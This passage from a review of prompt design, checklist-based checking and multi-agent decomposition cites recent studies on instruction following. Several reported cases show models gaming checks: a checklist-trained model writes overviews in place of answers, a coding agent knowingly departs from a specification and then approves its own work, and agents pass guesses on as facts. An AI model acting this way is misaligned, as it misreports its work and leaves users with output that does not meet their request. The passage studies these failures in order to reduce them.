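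Some rewriters have safeguards against such changes. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) lets its image-prompt rewriter return the prompt unchanged, and judges the resulting image against the original prompt. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) shortens skill files for agents. Its rewriter must preserve exact commands, thresholds and "do not" rules, must not invent facts, and must list what it kept, what it compressed and any risks. A user could check this list much faster than they could compare two long prompts.

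### Whether elaborate prompts still help

Many developers have the opposite problem, because years of fixes have made their prompts too long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the result and leave the method to the model. It warns that detailed procedures written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical. It also suggests reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. Anthropic similarly warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse. It says a short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every habit to avoid.

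Neither guide includes measurements to support this advice, but both companies can observe how customers' prompts perform. OpenAI still recommends stating the goal, the constraints and what counts as success, and Anthropic recommends explaining the reason for the request, so neither company is suggesting that prompts leave out information about the task.

Independent tests give partial support. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 35 techniques from ICSE 2026, the software engineering conference that also published Specine. They replaced each technique with a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a prompt that a model had generated from the technique's paper. The replacement did better than the original for between 37% and 63% of the techniques. Techniques for code generation and repair were among the easiest to replace, while those that gave the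 model extra information were harder to replace.

The study shows that a workaround for one model's weaknesses can lose its value within a year, as μFiX apparently did. It doesn't show that the same techniques would be useless with Sonnet 4.6, because the comparison changes both the model and the technique. The replacement prompts also weren't minimal, since they included a role, instructions and at least one example.

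In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared older and newer models from the same families on 218 Python functions. GPT-4o gained less from elaborate prompting than GPT-3.5 did, and sometimes did worse with it. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from examples, and results for the Mistral models were mixed. The effect therefore varies by family, but all six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

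Detailed prompts can still help a strong model. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), models proposed improvements to a neural network. The detailed prompt included a classification of possible methods, a structured reasoning procedure and a map of what had been covered. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's average best result from 91.13% to 92.15%. It helped Qwen3-30B more: with a simple prompt, that model never beat the 79.88% starting point, but with the detailed one it beat it by 2.4 to 9.3 points. Because the detailed prompt combined information with a procedure, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

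Relevance seems to matter more than length. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gave four models 90 problems, with up to ten attempts at each. GPT-OSS-120B solved 76 without guidance, 88 with guidance written for each problem, and 80 when that guidance was mixed with the guidance for all the other problems. The irrelevant text reduced the benefit of the useful guidance but didn't eliminate it, and the other three models showed the same pattern. In McMillan's experiment with instruction files, by contrast, adding lines had little effect on whether Claude followed one simple rule, so shortening a file won't necessarily make an agent follow it more reliably.

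Developers may hesitate to delete old instructions because nobody remembers why they are there. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) tested adding a comment to each instruction to explain its purpose. In simulated projects, files with these comments ended up 26.8 percentage points smaller relative to a reference size, but agents satisfied 2.9 percentage points fewer of the constraints. The test covered only 32 projects with one random seed, so the size of that trade-off is uncertain.

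Anthropic suggests removing old instructions if the model does better without them. A developer can test this by running the same tasks with and without them. For the customer list, a good candidate for removal is an instruction to inspect every entry, consider all possible exceptions and then choose a method. The library rule and the statement that capitals don't matter should stay, because even a much better model couldn't work them out from "remove duplicates".

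## Splitting a request into parts and checking each one

Even a clear request can contain so many conditions that the model misses one. An obvious remedy is decomposition, or splitting the request up, but the term covers two very different methods. One turns the conditions into a checklist and checks the result against each item. The other divides the work among several steps or agents.

For the request about customer names, if the user is sending letters, a checklist could be:

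- Does the program turn "Ann, ann, Bob" into "Ann, Bob"?
- Does it import only modules from the standard library?
- Does it keep the remaining names in their original order?

A single model can still write the whole program with access to the full request. If several agents divide the work, one might decide when two names match, another might write the code that removes entries, and a third might write the tests. The other two then need the first agent's decision about capitals. If the coding agent receives only the instruction "remove the repeated entries", it may keep "ann" even though the first agent interpreted the request correctly.

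### DeCRIM: decompose, critique, refine

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, automated the checklist for ordinary chat requests. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. A model lists the constraints in the request (decompose).
3. A critic model checks the answer against each constraint and describes any that it considers broken (critique).
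4. The first model receives the request, its own answer and the criticism, and writes a new answer (refine).

The last two steps repeat until the critic finds nothing wrong, up to ten times. The researchers tested this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on IFEval and on 302 requests from real users. One user asked for a mean, funny Twitter post with no hashtags, and all four models in the paper's example, including GPT-4, added hashtags.

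The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint. In the first row, Mistral got only a reminder to follow all the constraints.

| Who listed the constraints | Critic | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained as a critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| People | Mistral | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| People | Mistral, trained as a critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
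| People | The benchmark's own grader | 93.7 | 80.4 |

Improving the critic helped more than improving the list of constraints. Without special training, Mistral was very poor at finding broken constraints, with an F1 score of 21.9 out of 100. Training it on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments raised the score to 39.5.

Revising an answer based on an inaccurate critic can do about as much harm as good. Suppose an answer meets 90 of 100 constraints. If the critic finds half of the broken ones, the model can repair at most five. If the critic also wrongly flags a tenth of the 90 that were met, the model revises nine things that were already right. If half of those revisions do damage, they cancel nearly all of the gain.

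The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks because the critic also graded the answers. It shows that Mistral can usually fix an answer when told exactly where the grader marked it down. The trained critic had a smaller advantage of this kind on the real requests, since it had learned from the model that graded those answers, and its gain there was larger than on IFEval. The paper also reports each setup's score at its best-scoring number of rounds, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

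### Checklists in training

A developer can also use checklists to train a model, so that it needs less correction later. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this with 130,000 real chat requests. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each. People preferred these checklists to ones that a model extracted directly from the request 56% of the time, and preferred the direct ones 38% of the time.

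The larger model then scored pairs of answers on every item, with help from small programs for tasks such as counting letters. The model being trained learned to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher weighted average score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares this with other ways of choosing the better answer. InFoBench is another test of requests with several constraints.

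| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, strict, whole prompt | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Skywork, a specialized scoring model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because it used the same judge without the checklist. Judging answers as a whole made the model worse on both tests. But the checklist hardly changed the strict IFEval score, so its main benefit was on more open-ended constraints.

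Models can also learn to satisfy a checklist without doing the task. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response directly address the request.

Later work has refined the scoring. *CM2* (2026) uses yes-or-no items to train agents that call tools over several turns, on the grounds that a judge's answers to such questions vary less than open-ended scores. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewards the share of items a response satisfies, and identifies errors that arise when the judge is wrong about an item or when an incomplete response earns partial credit. If the checklist for the customer names had five items, a program that imported pandas but satisfied the other four would earn 80% of the reward, even though the user couldn't use it.

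### When the checker shares the misreading

DeCRIM doesn't seem to help current coding agents. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, tested it with GPT-5.6-Luna on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They compared it with their own method, SATISFIX, as well as Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its work over several rounds, and ProgCo, in which the model writes a program to check its work. They averaged each result over four runs.

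| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 44.25 | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25 | $0.65 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24 | $2.02 |
| ProgCo | 46.24 | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22 | $0.90 |

DeCRIM added almost no overhead, which suggests that the agent rarely found anything to fix. Wang and Zhang think this is because the agent has already accepted its own reasons for departing from the request. In one task, a method had to fix failed fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite those fields, describing it in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". If such an agent later checks the item "preserves structured fields", it can apply its own loose definition and answer yes. Similarly, an agent that takes "duplicates" to mean identical strings will find none in "Ann, ann,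 Bob".

SATISFIX tries to get around this before the agent writes any code. It sends the agent a message, supposedly from the project's maintainers, saying that they may revise the task description and asking where the agent decided to handle a requirement differently from the text, and why. The agent can then report its choice as advice about the description, without having to call it a mistake. The next message says that the maintainers didn't write the first one and that the task hasn't changed, and tells the agent to check each reported choice against the description.

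In the example, the agent went back to the correct design and passed all 69 tests. In all, GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks, and it solved 55.7% of them with SATISFIX compared with 47.1% without it. On the other 52 tasks the difference was only 1.4 points, which suggests that the method works by exposing these choices. The evidence that the advisor role is essential is weaker. Removing it lowered the score from 49.6% to 43.4%, but that gap amounts to seven tasks and comes from one run of each version.

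Reconsidering too many choices at once may lead an agent to solve fewer tasks. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, it solved 44.4% with SATISFIX and 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that changing these choices together helped less because the agent's plan depended on many of them.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a separate verifier agent with a fresh context, which doesn't contain the reasons that led the first agent to accept its choice. The experiment didn't include one. A fresh context can't make up for a weak checker. In DeCRIM, Mistral checked each constraint in a separate prompt and still missed many violations. The verifier also needs the user's own words, including any earlier mention of the letters. If it gets only the first agent's summary, "remove identical strings", it will approve a program that keeps both Ann and ann.

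### Constraints that depend on each other

A flat checklist treats every constraint as separate. Suppose the user adds, "If the entries have email addresses, compare those. Otherwise, compare the names and ignore capitals." A checklist with the items "compares email addresses" and "ignores capitals in names" loses the condition, so a program that correctly handles "Ann, ann, Bob" seems to fail the first item because there are no email addresses to compare.

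Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench to test such requests. In its 1,150 prompts, constraints can apply together, in sequence, or only under a certain condition, and these structures can also be nested. The scoring uses yes-or-no questions, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and keeps track of which questions depend on others:

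final mark for a question = its own mark × the marks of all the questions it depends on

A model that chooses the wrong branch of a condition gets no credit for carrying out that branch well. This scoring agreed with people's judgments between pairs of answers 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% when it ignored the dependencies.

Models of the time struggled with conditional instructions. Wen and colleagues wrote groups of prompts that shared the same nested conditions but changed the details so that each branch applied in turn. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 got every prompt right in only 14.9% of these groups.

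Breaking such prompts into steps didn't help. The researchers divided them by hand and had GPT-3.5 Turbo work through the parts in separate turns. Its average score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%, and on the most deeply nested prompts that combined sequences with conditions, it fell from 48.2% to 41.5%. The researchers suspect that mistakes in early steps carried over into later ones, much as they do when a user reveals a request gradually. However, they tested only one old model and didn't divide prompts whose constraints all apply at once. The experiment is therefore evidence against separating dependent steps, but it doesn't show whether separating independent ones helps.

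### Writing a specification before the code

Developers can have one agent work out what a program should do and another write it, instead of dividing the programming. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate 200 existing command-line programs using the documentation and a working copy of each, but not the source code.

The specification agent runs the program with unusual inputs, combinations of options and deliberate errors, then writes what it finds in a file under headings such as "Output format" and "Edge cases". The coding agent starts with a fresh context and is given the documentation, the working copy and this file. The table compares this two-agent setup with a single agent that explores and codes in one session.

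| Model | Tests passed, one agent (%) | Tests passed, specification first (%) | Extra cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7 | 40.8 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5 | 31.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 130 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1 | 41.8 | 51 |

Part of the benefit comes from having a written record. At turn 4 of one run without a specification, GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions in a program, then never mentioned six of them again. The finished program lacked those six and failed 126 tests as a result.

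The two setups had different budgets. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the single agents all stopped on their own, far short of their 1,000-turn limit. This shows that a higher limit wouldn't have helped, but the main comparison doesn't rule out that a single agent could have done as well if its prompt had told it to explore thoroughly and write a specification before coding.

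Specifications also introduce errors. The researchers examined 50 failed tests from runs with a specification. In 20 of them, the specification had left something out, described it wrongly or been too vague. For example, if a specification omits the error code for bad input, the coding agent has to guess it. In another 26, the specification was right but the coding agent didn't follow it, which looks more like non-compliance or inability than misreading.

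ProgramBench also suits this method unusually well, because the specification agent can run the original program to find the right behavior. The customer list has no such program, so a specification agent would have to ask the user about capitalization or guess. A guess would carry the same risk as a silent rewrite.

### Plans that a person approves

In spec-driven development, a person can catch such a guess by reading the specification before coding starts. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this practice. In spec-first development, the specification guides the initial code and may then go out of date. In spec-anchored development, the team maintains the specification alongside the code and uses tests to keep the two consistent. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the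 code from it.

Approval helps only if the plan makes the uncertain choices visible. A plan to "remove duplicate customers" repeats the request's ambiguity, and a user can approve it without noticing. If the plan is instead to "treat Ann and ann as the same customer", the user can see the choice and object to it. Small differences in wording can matter too. One practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reported that their team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. EPIC is a set of 40 practices for making such expectations explicit.

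There is much more advice about this approach than evidence that it works. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, note that most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and examined 266 active and popular projects. Detailed specifications may help agents but go out of date easily. The practitioners mostly described checking the code against the specification when they finished a change, rather than continuing to check afterwards. Benchmarks don't fill the gap, because the usual coding tests assume a sound specification and grade only the code (*SLR-Eval*, 2026).

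Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* recommends having Claude write a plan that begins with the decisions the reviewer is most likely to change, such as the structure of the data and anything users will see. The reviewer then gives the approved plan and any prototype to a new session, in which the agent records every point where it has to depart from the plan. This is sensible, and it draws the reviewer's attention to the places where a misreading would do the most harm, but the guide contains no measurements, so the only support for the advice is the vendor's word. The guide also acknowledges that planning isn't always enough, because some problems appear only during the work.

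### What gets lost between agents

Each time one agent hands work to another, it writes a new prompt, which can leave out or change part of the request. MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in systems with several agents, has categories for disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification, and ignoring another agent's input.

In a team of models, the label "disobeying the specification" can make it unclear where a failure began. If the coordinator misreads the user's request and tells a worker to remove identical strings, a worker that does so has followed its own prompt, even though the team has broken the user's specification.

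MAST covers systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that each keep a private context. It adds "scope distortion", which it treats as a more acute form of disobeying the specification, and "delegation without integration", which corresponds to ignoring another agent's input. Some of MAST's failures, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation's history, don't occur here because the agents share no process.

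Agents can also pass on guesses as facts. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) categorizes failed runs on puzzles that agents had to solve together. Agents stated wrong counts without confirming them in 64 runs, failed to clarify conflicting constraints in a meeting task in 33, and made moves in a cube puzzle without confirming the layout in 109. These totals are rough. When four experts judged whether the agents had established the facts they needed, their agreement was only 0.398, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

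There is a theoretical reason to expect some loss. Call the user's request *R*, the message to the next agent *M* and that agent's answer *A*. If the agent sees only *M*, then

I(R; A) ≤ I(R; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However well the second agent works, its answer can't reflect anything about the request that the message left out. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this result, known as the data processing inequality, to argue that one agent should do better than several on the same budget. In its experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several steps of reasoning when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. The argument no longer applies if every agent also gets the original request, which is a cheap precaution. And it covers only what information is available,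 so a team could still win if one agent makes poor use of a very long prompt.

Equal budgets are also hard to arrange. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, but the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with a coordinator averaged 27.7. Without a limit on each run, a team may win because it did more work. A stricter comparison would set that limit and count everything the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other.

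### When splitting is worth it

A checklist is most useful when a request has many independent constraints that are easy to check. In the earlier example, a model that met each of 20 constraints 98% of the time met all of them 67% of the time. If a checker finds and fixes half of the failures without causing new ones, the rate for each constraint rises to 99% and the chance of meeting all 20 rises to 82%.

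But this assumes that the model read the request correctly. If there is only an 80% chance of that, the full success rate is

0.80 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 53% without the checker

0.80 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 65% with it

and even a perfect checker can't raise it above 80% if it shares the model's reading. Raising the chance of a correct reading from 80% to 95%, with no checker at all, gives 63%. Doing both gives 78%.

Dividing the work is riskier when a condition spans the parts. If two agents each remove duplicates from half of a customer list, and "Ann" is in one half and "ann" in the other, neither agent will find the duplicate. Each half will pass its own check, but the combined list will be wrong. Someone also has to check the whole result against the original request.

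Misreading a request does the most damage when a coordinator copies the mistake into every agent's instructions. If a user wants duplicates removed from a customer list before sending letters, and the coordinator treats "Ann" and "ann" as different customers, the code, the tests and the verifier's checklist will all contain the same mistake. The user can prevent this by including one example, "Ann, ann, Bob becomes Ann, Bob", and having the coordinator pass it to every agent unchanged.
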